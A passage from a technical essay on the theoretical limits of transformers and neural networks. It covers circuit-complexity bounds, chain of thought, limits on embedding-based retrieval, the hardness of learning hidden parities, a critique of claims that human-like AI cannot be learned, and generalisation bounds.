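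2. Anything the network computes from that vector alone, such as the output of the MLP, fits in a lookup table with $n^C$ rows. A circuit can use one AND gate to recognise each row and OR gates to collect the answers. An attention score depends on two vectors, so its table has $n^{2C}$ rows.
3. Attention also has to add up contributions from all $n$ positions. If these are whole numbers no larger than $n^c$, the total is at most $n^{c+1}$. For each $k$ up to that maximum, one threshold gate can test whether the total is at least $k$, provided that a bit worth $2^j$ enters the gate $2^j$ times. Another lookup turns the results into binary digits.
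4. Every step takes constant depth and polynomially many gates, and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole transformer does too.

The depth stays small because a transformer processes all positions at once, which also lets it train quickly on parallel hardware. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits.

Being inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ only limits the transformer on tasks outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and theorists have proved very few natural tasks to be outside it. The relevant classes are nested:

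$$\mathsf{TC}^0\subseteq\mathsf{NC}^1\subseteq\mathsf{L}\subseteq\mathsf{P}\subseteq\mathsf{NP}$$

$\mathsf{NC}^1$ circuits have two-input gates and depth proportional to $\log n$. $\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems a program can solve with about $\log n$ bits of memory, $\mathsf{P}$ those it can solve in polynomial time, and $\mathsf{NP}$ those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Each class contains the one before it, but nobody has proved that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains anything outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so most of the limits are conditional.

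| Task | A log-precision transformer cannot solve it in one pass if |
|---|---|
| Say where five cups end up after $n$ shuffles | $\mathsf{TC}^0\ne\mathsf{NC}^1$ |
| Decide whether a path joins two points in a graph | $\mathsf{TC}^0\ne\mathsf{L}$ |
| Decide whether a given grammar can generate a given string | $\mathsf{TC}^0\ne\mathsf{P}$ |
| Decide whether some true-or-false values satisfy a list of conditions (SAT) | $\mathsf{TC}^0\ne\mathsf{NP}$ |
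| Compute the permanent of a matrix | no assumption needed |

A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that the cup problem is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Because the classes are nested, $\mathsf{TC}^0\ne\mathsf{NC}^1$ would imply all the other inequalities in the table.

To compute the permanent, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products over all such choices. For a matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, it is $ad+bc$. The unconditional result combines two theorems. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) places these transformers in a version of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ with a stricter uniformity condition. Eric Allender had shown in 1999 that the permanent is outside this class. The limit is unsurprising, since computing the permanent is at least as hard as counting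 the solutions to a SAT problem.

### Attention spread over a long input

Michael Hahn's earlier result, from 2020, is easy to overstate. Hahn studied parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. He began with transformers that use "hard" attention, where each attention head reads only from its highest-scoring position. Such transformers cannot compute parity on long strings. As Merrill and Sabharwal recount, later work showed that they can compute only functions in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, the version of $\mathsf{TC}^0$ with only AND, OR and NOT gates. Circuits of this kind cannot even compute whether most of the input bits are 1.

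Real models use soft attention, which mixes all the positions. If every attention score lies between $-B$ and $B$, the softmax gives any one position a weight of at most

$$\frac{e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}}=\frac{e^{2B}}{n}$$

Changing one early token therefore shifts what the last position receives by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$. If later steps magnify differences by at most a fixed factor, the network's final probability also moves by only about $1/n$. But flipping any bit changes the parity, so on a long string the network must give almost the same probability to two inputs with opposite answers. It cannot answer both correctly with high confidence.

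The transformer can still be right, because probabilities just above and just below one half give different answers. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed this in 2022 by setting the weights of a soft-attention transformer by hand so that it computed parity correctly at every length, although training rarely finds such weights. They also showed that layer normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size, can enlarge the difference and restore the confidence. Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 that transformers can also handle Hahn's other example, checking whether two kinds of nested brackets match, if the nesting has a fixed maximum depth.

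### Counting the bits that attention can carry

Another kind of proof avoids conjectures about circuit classes by counting how much information can move between tokens. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) applies this method to a single layer that must compute $f(g(x))$ when the prompt lists the values of $f$ and $g$ and then gives $x$. The layer produces its answer at the token for $x$, whose query vector depends on $x$ but not on $g(x)$. The information that token receives from the tokens listing $f$ must therefore be enough to determine $f(g(x))$ for every possible value of $g(x)$. For each head, those tokens can contribute only a weighted sum of value vectors and the total of the weights. With $H$ heads, vectors of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits per number, this comes to $H(d+1)p$ bits. The table of a function on $n$ items takes $n\log_2 n$ bits, so if that is more than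 $H(d+1)p$, the layer must get some answers wrong.

For a layer the size of GPT-3's, the limit takes effect when $n$ is roughly 15,000. GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer with 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits per number, one layer could carry about 198,000 bits. A function on 15,000 items needs about 208,000. However, GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, far too few to hold such a table, and this calculation covers only one of its 96 layers.

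Extending the argument to several layers took new ideas. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit for any constant number of layers. Their task is a chain of $L$ functions in which each answer, together with another number from the query, becomes the input to the next function:

$$i_1=z_1(i_0),\quad i_2=z_2(w_1,i_1),\quad \dots,\quad i_L=z_L(w_{L-1},i_{L-1})$$

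The prompt lists the functions in the reverse of the order the network needs them, with $z_L$ first and the query $w$ last. In the transformers behind chatbots, each token can use information only from earlier tokens (causal masking), so the positions that hold $z_L$ have no information about the rest of the prompt.

The proof goes through the layers one at a time. After each layer it finds a large set of possible versions of the early functions that the later positions cannot tell apart, because all of them would have led to the same messages. If such a set survives all $L$ layers, the last position must give the same answer for every version of $z_L$ in it, although the correct answers differ. The result is that $L$ layers fail whenever

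$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

A much smaller transformer can do the task if it has one more layer. Its number of parameters grows only as a power of $\log n$.

Prompts of realistic length, however, never meet this condition. With GPT-3's layer size, $Hdp$ is about 197,000. For two layers the exponent is $1/256$, so the prompt would need about $197{,}000^{256}\approx 10^{1355}$ tokens for the theorem to apply. For one layer it would need about $10^{85}$. The separate single-layer result starts to apply at thousands of items, so the multi-layer bound is probably very loose. It is still useful because it proves that depth matters without relying on any conjecture.

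### What written steps change

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude models that condition on their own earlier output, as models do in chain of thought. Each token the model writes adds another pass through the layers, so the total depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

Chen and colleagues show that one layer is enough for the chain of functions if the model may write $L$ intermediate steps. The model looks up $i_1$ and writes it, then uses it to look up $i_2$, and so on. This was the first proof that chain of thought helps that did not rely on an unproved conjecture. Writing intermediate steps also works for the cups. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a model can write the current arrangement after each shuffle, which takes about $n$ steps for $n$ shuffles.

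*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much power a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps grows only like $\log n$, the model gains little. With a number of steps proportional to $n$, and a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation, it can recognise every pattern that a machine with fixed memory can, including the cups. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in $n$, the model can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$.

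The constructions need roughly one token for each step of the algorithm they imitate, so an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps would need about 100 million tokens for an input of length 10,000. Chain of thought also cannot solve problems outside $\mathsf{P}$ if the number of steps stays polynomial. Anyone claiming that a transformer cannot do something therefore has to state how many tokens the transformer may write and whether it has an external memory.

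### From a growing input to a real model

Even a claim restricted to one pass is hard to apply to a real model, because the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a maximum input length, and in principle a large enough lookup table could handle every input up to that length. The circuit theorems imply that any given network will start making mistakes at some length, but they do not give that length, which may be far greater than anyone will use.

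The recent refutation of another conjecture shows how large this gap can be. The exponential time hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a version of SAT with three variables per condition, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this removed the basis for many other hardness results. Yet the new algorithm saves no time in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The transformer results do not depend on this hypothesis, but most of them depend on similar unproved statements.

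The assumption about precision is less of a problem. Early proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision, which no computer can provide. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, while $\log_2 n$ is about 20 for an input of a million tokens. As $n$ grows, fixed precision is more restrictive than precision that grows like $\log n$, so a limit for log-precision transformers also holds for fixed-precision ones.

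A proof that no transformer solves SAT would only show that each one makes a mistake on some input. A transformer could still be right 99.9% of the time, or on every problem people care about. The success that Utsho and colleagues reported for GPT-5 Pro on fairly hard logic puzzles of this kind is not evidence against the theorem, because the puzzles were small and the model wrote a chain of thought. The single-layer result on $f(g(x))$ is more informative about how often a model fails, because it also gives a lower bound on the error rate when $f$ is a random function.

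### A limit on search with vectors

One recent theorem does give numerical limits at sizes that engineers work with. Many search systems use embedding models, which are networks that turn each document and each query into a single vector, and return the $k$ documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many dimensions $d$ the vectors need for every possible set of $k$ documents to be returned for some query.

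They assume that all vectors have length 1, and that the right documents beat the others by a score of at least $2\gamma$. Take two different sets $S$ and $T$ of $k$ documents, with a document $i$ that is only in $S$ and a document $j$ that is only in $T$. The query $u_S$ scores $i$ above $j$ by at least $2\gamma$, and $u_T$ scores $j$ above $i$ by at least as much. Adding the two inequalities gives

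$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

Since $v_i-v_j$ has length at most 2, the two queries must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions a ball's volume is proportional to the $d$th power of its radius, so there is room for at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ of them. With $n$ documents, this means

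$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

Weller and colleagues use $\gamma=0.1$, which they consider roughly standard for working models. At that value, a system that could return any set of 100 documents from a million would need at least 425 dimensions. Returning any set of 1,000 from ten million would require at least 4,257, but the largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096, and those used for web search usually have fewer than 1,000. Training cannot remove this limit. But few users need every set of 1,000 documents to be available, and for pairs of documents, 19 dimensions satisfy the bound even with ten billion documents.

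The limit depends on the margin $\gamma$. With exact arithmetic and no margin, five dimensions would be enough to retrieve any pair from any number of documents. Give each document its own number $t$ and the vector $(1,t,t^2,t^3,t^4)$, scaled to length 1. To retrieve documents $a$ and $b$, use the coefficients of

$$-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

as the query, also scaled to length 1. The score is zero for $a$ and $b$ and negative for all other documents. With 46 documents spaced evenly between −1 and 1, though, some of the gaps between scores are already smaller than a hundred-thousandth, so small errors in the vectors would change the results.

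To test real systems, the researchers built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short invented profiles and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has two right answers, all drawn from the same 46 profiles, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. Embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100 results. On a version with only the 46 profiles, the best embedding model got less than 60% of the right ones into its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it had the 46 profiles in its prompt.

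These failures go well beyond what the theorem implies. For pairs from 46 documents and $\gamma=0.1$, the theorem requires only three dimensions. When the researchers set the vectors directly by optimisation, without a language model, 12 were enough. Models with thousands of dimensions must be failing for some other reason. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised the share of right profiles in the top ten only from near zero to 2.8%, but a model could learn the task when it trained on the test questions themselves.

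The paper also extrapolates from small optimisation runs to estimate that 1,024-dimensional vectors can handle all pairs from up to about four million documents, and 4,096-dimensional vectors all pairs from up to 250 million. These estimates are useful for judging what current methods can achieve, but they don't prove a limit. Suitable vectors may exist even when an optimiser fails to find them, as the five-dimensional construction illustrates.

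### Why stronger theorems are missing

Limits as firm as this one are rare for larger networks because they would require circuit lower bounds, which are proofs that a task needs more than a certain number of gates. Threshold units can imitate AND, OR and NOT, so polynomial-size networks of unrestricted depth can do everything that polynomial-size circuits can, including run every polynomial-time algorithm. One problem they might not be able to solve is Clique, the general version of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proof that no polynomial-size network can solve Clique, whatever its weights, would also prove $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$. Fortnow makes the converse point in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that proving $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$ would require showing that every possible set of weights fails on a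 problem like Clique, and then ruling out all other efficient algorithms.

Networks of fixed depth ought to be easier, but even there a known obstacle blocks the most common kind of proof. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that most existing lower bounds had the same pattern, which they called a natural proof. It identifies a property of functions that

- no function in the weak class has,
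- a fair share of all functions have, and
- a program can check reasonably quickly from a function's full table of values.

Now suppose that the weak class contains pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A random function would often have the property and a pseudorandom one never would, so checking for the property would be such a test. The property therefore cannot exist. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold later constructed functions in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ that are pseudorandom under standard cryptographic assumptions. If those assumptions hold, no natural proof can show that a task is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The obstacle does not apply to $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which is too weak to contain such functions, which is why theorists could prove that parity is outside it. According to Chen and colleagues, the same obstacle applies to proofs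 that ordinary ReLU networks benefit from extra depth, from four layers upwards, if the functions are reasonably well behaved.

Chen and colleagues got past the difficulty by relying on causal masking, which lets tokens draw only on earlier ones. Their proof depends on the resulting restriction on information flow. They show that a comparable lower bound for a transformer in which every token can draw on every other would imply a breakthrough for threshold circuits.

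AI systems proved several famous lower bounds in 2026, but none of the main ones settles the question for threshold circuits. On 23 November Anthropic, and a few hours later OpenAI, released proofs of $\mathsf{VP}\ne\mathsf{VNP}$, an algebraic counterpart of $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$ that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. Such circuits can compute the determinant, for which some of the products in the permanent's sum get a minus sign, with polynomially many gates. Fortnow sets out the new result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For an $n\times n$ matrix, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

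$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

gates, where $\Omega$ stands for "at least some constant times". Any polynomial $n^c$ equals $2^{c\log n}$, so this grows faster than every polynomial, though much more slowly than the roughly $2^n$ gates of the best known method. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs end with diagonalisation, which builds something that differs from every item on a list, and this should be what lets them avoid the natural-proofs obstacle.

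Neither proof applies to neural networks. An arithmetic circuit can only compute polynomials, and the ReLU function, $\max(z,0)$, is not a polynomial. Fortnow also points out that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary logic circuits, and that the result does not imply the corresponding statement about logic circuits.

OpenAI's other results from that autumn are also only indirectly relevant. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of its October papers in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields, lists a result on circuits of depth three and several on arithmetic and quantum circuits. One title is about polynomial threshold functions, but these correspond to single gates of a more general kind, and none of the titles is about a lower bound for threshold circuits. In November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson wrote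 in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$, but this result is also about arithmetic. For $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the position seems unchanged since March, when *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), a study of how mastery of basic concepts carries over to the concepts that build on them, left the question open for general threshold circuits and hence for standard transformers.

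Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that $\mathsf{P}$ versus $\mathsf{NP}$ was also still open on 3 December 2026. Aaronson had lowered their confidence that the two classes differ from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after $\mathsf{VP}\ne\mathsf{VNP}$ was proved. Fortnow is also convinced that they differ but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Even a proof might change little for the networks people use because, as Fortnow notes, $\mathsf{P}\ne\mathsf{NP}$ could be true while neural networks do perfectly well on the problems that matter in practice.

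## Limits on what training can find

Even when an architecture has weights that would do a task perfectly, training may never find them. This is a limit on learnability rather than expressivity. The standard example is again parity, but here only an unknown subset of the input bits counts, which makes the task much harder to learn.

### Parity on a hidden subset

Someone secretly picks a subset $S$ of $n$ positions. Each training example is a random string of $n$ bits, labeled 1 if it has an odd number of ones at the positions in $S$ and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn to label new strings.

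A small network can express the answer. If $s$ is the sum of the bits in $S$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)+\cdots$$

zigzags between 0 at even values of $s$ and 1 at odd values. One hidden layer with a unit for each bit in $S$ is therefore enough.

The examples also contain enough information to find $S$. Let $v_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is in $S$ and 0 if not. Each example is then a linear equation in the $v_i$, in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. With three positions, suppose that 101 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0:

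$$v_1+v_3=1,\qquad v_2+v_3=1,\qquad v_1+v_2+v_3=0$$

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $v_2=1$, so $v_3=0$ and $v_1=1$, and the hidden subset is the first two positions. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to $n$.

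Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, does far worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units, which is wide enough to express every parity. Learning became harder as the number of input bits, $n$, rose, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training.

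### Why the gradient carries so little information

Gradient descent works from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step it computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, let $h_S$ be the target function and $f_w$ the network with weights $w$, and take half the average squared error as the loss. Its derivative with respect to the weight $w_j$ is

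$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[f_w(x)\,g_j(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[h_S(x)\,g_j(x)\right],\qquad g_j=\frac{\partial f_w}{\partial w_j}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all inputs. The first term is the same whatever $S$ is. Everything the gradient reveals about the hidden subset is in the second term, the correlation between the target and $g_j$.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product $h_S h_T$ is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which is $+1$ for half of all strings and $-1$ for the other half. A network that computes the parity of 49 of the 50 hidden positions therefore still gets exactly half of the inputs wrong, so its score does not show that it is only one position short.

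There are $2^n$ possible targets. Because they are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular directions of unit length, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\sum_S \left(\mathbb{E}[h_S\,g_j]\right)^2=\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$$

For each $g_j$, the squared signals across all $2^n$ targets sum to $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$, so their average over a random choice of $S$ is $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/2^n$. Summing over all the weights shows that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most $G^2/2^n$, where $G^2 = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$, which is the bound Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved.

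At $n=100$, the squared size of the signal is about $2^{-100} \approx 10^{-30}$ times $G^2$, so the signal is typically about $10^{-15}$ times $G$. A 32-bit number keeps only about seven significant digits. Sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. An average over $m$ random examples has an error of roughly $1/\sqrt m$, so reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about $10^{30}$ examples. The derivation does not depend on the architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help unless $G$ becomes astronomically large.

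The randomness of $S$ is essential. If the designer knows the subset in advance, they can simply start the network at the right weights.

### What exact gradients would allow

Training could in principle use even a tiny signal in exact gradients, so a formal proof that it fails has to assume some error in them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) restates such a theorem. In it, an adversary adds errors of up to about $e^{-n/3}$ to the gradients, which is about $10^{-15}$ for $n = 100$ bits. After any polynomial number of steps, the network's error rate is still exponentially close to 50% for almost every target.

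*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) shows why that assumption is needed. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from one example or a small batch instead of averaging over all inputs. The gradient on a single example can depend strongly on that example's bits and label. According to Abbe and Sandon, exact stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from carefully chosen starting weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) adds that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. The small average signal therefore does not by itself prove that stochastic gradient descent fails.

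Abbe and Sandon's proofs cover training with a little noise or limited memory. One theorem applies when each update includes random noise with a variance of at least $2^{-n/10}$ and training takes fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps. Under these conditions, for large enough $n$, no network of polynomial size beats guessing by more than $2^{-n/10}$. At 1,000 bits, this rules out learning in fewer than about $10^{30}$ steps, even when the noise has a variance of only $10^{-30}$. At 100 bits, the theorem would cover only about a thousand steps, so at moderate sizes it is much weaker than the experiments.

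They also give a measure of which tasks are hard in this way. Draw two targets $F$ and $F'$ at random from the family of possible targets, and average the square of their correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\!\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, F(x)F'(x)\right)^2\right]$$

For parities this "cross-predictability" is the probability of drawing the same subset twice. If $S$ can be any subset, it is $2^{-n}$. If $S$ has exactly $k$ members, it is $1/\binom nk$. For 100 bits, that is one in 161,700 when $k=3$ and about $10^{-29}$ when $k=50$. Noisy gradient descent fails when $k$ grows with $n$, but it can succeed when $k$ is fixed, for instance if the first layer computes all the products of $k$ bits.

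Abbe and Sandon do not think that recognising images or sounds is hard in this sense. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network's output probably already correlates slightly with that pixel's colour, and training can gradually improve on that slight correlation, whereas a large hidden parity has no partly right answer to start from.

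*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) draws the same distinction for ReLU networks as a class. Gradient descent on the full loss cannot learn, in polynomially many steps, every function that ReLU networks of width proportional to $n$ can express, because parities are among those functions. This only means that some targets are hard. Most others might still be easy.

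### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity becomes learnable when the training data include intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this using sets of $k$ small images, each of a sloping line, with the parity of the slopes as the label. A network that also received the slope of each line learned the task within 2,500 training steps, while one that received only the final label made no progress in 20,000 steps for larger $k$.

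*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) turned this into a theorem about hidden parities. A simple sequence model needs only polynomially many updates if the training data label the intermediate results, but exponentially many if they don't. Kim and Suzuki then proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. They pair up the hidden bits, compute the parity of each pair, and repeat this with the results until one bit is left. Eight hidden bits give four intermediate results, then two, then the answer. Each step involves only two bits, so with 100 positions there are 4,950 possible pairs at the first level, compared with about $10^{30}$ subsets. If the training data give the correct intermediate results, a single gradient update is enough.

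That transformer still has to write out the intermediate steps when it answers. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can remove them. Let $z_t$ be the parity of the first $t$ hidden bits. A one-layer transformer first learns to write $z_1,z_2,\dots,z_k$ in order. Training then continues on data without $z_1$, so the model must produce $z_2$ directly from the input. Next $z_2$ is removed, and so on. At each stage the model already computes the previous parity in one pass and has to find only one more position. By the end it computes the final parity in a single pass for every possible input, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

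The proof relies on a convenient architecture with the zigzag function built in, so training only has to find which bits to add. But the researchers also tested an ordinary two-layer ReLU network on 25 bits, with 12 of them in the hidden set $S$ and a tenth of the labels deliberately wrong. Direct training failed, while training with hints that the researchers gradually removed succeeded. Another paper, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), also proves that training on the final label alone fails when the gradients are only approximate.

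In other experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, transformers learned to track a running total that wraps around like a clock, over 15 to 25 steps. Removing the written steps often left accuracy intact on inputs like those in training but lowered it on inputs from another distribution, probably because the networks had learned shortcuts.

The network that fails under direct training and the one that succeeds with hints can have the same architecture, so the parity theorem describes a limit of a training set-up. A claim that a model cannot learn a task must therefore specify what its trainers may put in the data. However, the hints reveal the secret. The first intermediate result is one of the hidden bits, so whoever writes the hints must already know $S$. If nobody does, someone must first find it by another method. This is easy for parity, using Gaussian elimination, but may not be easy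 for other tasks.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot produce human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim about learnability. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition by machine learning is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it, and that current systems are at best "decoys".

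Their argument concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

- Human cognition is a form of computation, so some algorithm does produce human behaviour.
- The engineer can repeatedly sample pairs of a situation and a human behaviour from the true distribution $\mathcal D$, without errors or bias.
- Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
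- The resulting program only has to do slightly better than chance.

For the last condition, let $B$ be the set of all behaviours and $B_s$ those that a human might show in situation $s$. The program $A$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

where $n$ measures the complexity of the situations and $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. The method itself only has to work with a probability $\delta(n)$ that meets the same condition. Since all these conditions make the engineer's task easier, van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers must face at least as much difficulty.

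The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. Given samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, the task is to decide whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A learning method that always found a better-than-chance program when one existed would solve this problem, because one could run it on the samples and then check its program on fresh ones. So if efficient algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems, no efficient method can always find such a program when one exists.

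Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the claim, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learned from human behaviour might fail on the artificial distributions in Hirahara's problem. It would then not solve that problem, and there would be no contradiction. The proof shows only that no efficient method learns from every such distribution, which theorists already knew.

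If the argument were sound, replacing human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, would show that no method can learn to classify them. Networks have done so since 2012. Guerzhoy notes that the argument would even apply to deciding whether an image is darker than mid-grey. The argument is like calling one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when that problem may belong to an easy special case.

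Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the apparent success of current AI is compatible with their theorem because performance will not scale up to more complex situations. This reply assumes the theorem is about human behaviour, so it does not answer the objection. According to Guerzhoy, they also stress that the proof excludes distributions no fast program can sample from. This restriction excludes very little, because a fast program can produce endless ungrammatical nonsense that no human would utter, or the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. The objection seems to me decisive against the proof, though it does not show that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not say that it is.

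To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human behaviour precisely enough to reduce a hard problem to learning it. They might use the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including some whose outputs are hard to predict. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include what they write down, learning may be much easier, as it is with parity. Without these notes, the problem may become artificial. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but we learn little about human cognition from that.

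Guerzhoy (2026) surveys sceptical arguments in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* and finds that a surprising number of them are claims about learnability. For example, people who argue that language models lack a model of the world usually grant, at least implicitly, that a large enough network could contain one, so the open question is whether training on text would produce it. Even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not precise enough or because the available theorems concern only the worst case.

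### What a theorem about real training would need

The no-free-lunch theorems show how little one can prove without assumptions about the data. Suppose every way of labelling the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits with 0 or 1 is equally likely. After any number of examples, each unseen string is still equally likely to have either label, so every learner, including a human, averages 50% on the unseen strings. Learning methods succeed in practice because real data have regularities and the methods have preferences, or inductive biases, that match them. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector all over an image and are easy to train on natural images. A proof that training on real data fails would require a mathematical description of those regularities, which nobody has for human language. It would also require knowing which of the many possible weight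 settings training reaches.

Generalisation bounds try to do without both. They limit how much a network's error rate on new examples can exceed its error rate on the training examples. The simplest version counts weight settings. For one fixed network, the probability that its error on $N$ random examples understates its true error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. If there are $M$ possible settings, the probability that this happens for any of them is at most $M$ times as large. Setting the total to $\delta$ gives

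$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images to tell whether a 13-by-13 grid had an odd number of black squares. The network has about 55,000 weights, so at 32 bits each, $\ln M$ is about 1.2 million, and the formula gives $\epsilon\approx 25$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.1 would take about 61 million images.

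More careful bounds are smaller, but any bound that covers all possible weights has the same weakness. In the experiment, the network learned to label the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. A bound for all weights has to allow for networks like this, which have memorised their examples. Such a bound would give the same $\epsilon$ for a task that a network could easily learn, such as telling whether the top left square is black.

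Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, extended the counting approach about as far as it can go in generality. For classification, they proved that any fixed network without loops, built from standard parts, has training and true error within $\epsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$N\ \ge\ C\,\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

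Here $C$ is a universal constant and $K$ depends only on the architecture. The theorem covers transformers with a fixed input length and holds even if the weights can be arbitrarily large. But since practically every architecture passes this test, Kratsios and colleagues conclude that it is too coarse to distinguish them. They do not claim that training finds good weights. With hidden parities, for example, gradient descent does not find the answer even though a few more than $n$ examples usually determine it.

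Other bounds take the task's structure into account. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound for learning the parity of all the input bits with chain of thought, and a much less favourable one without it. This agrees with experimental results. However, parity has a one-line definition, and applying the method to any other task would require a comparable description of that task.

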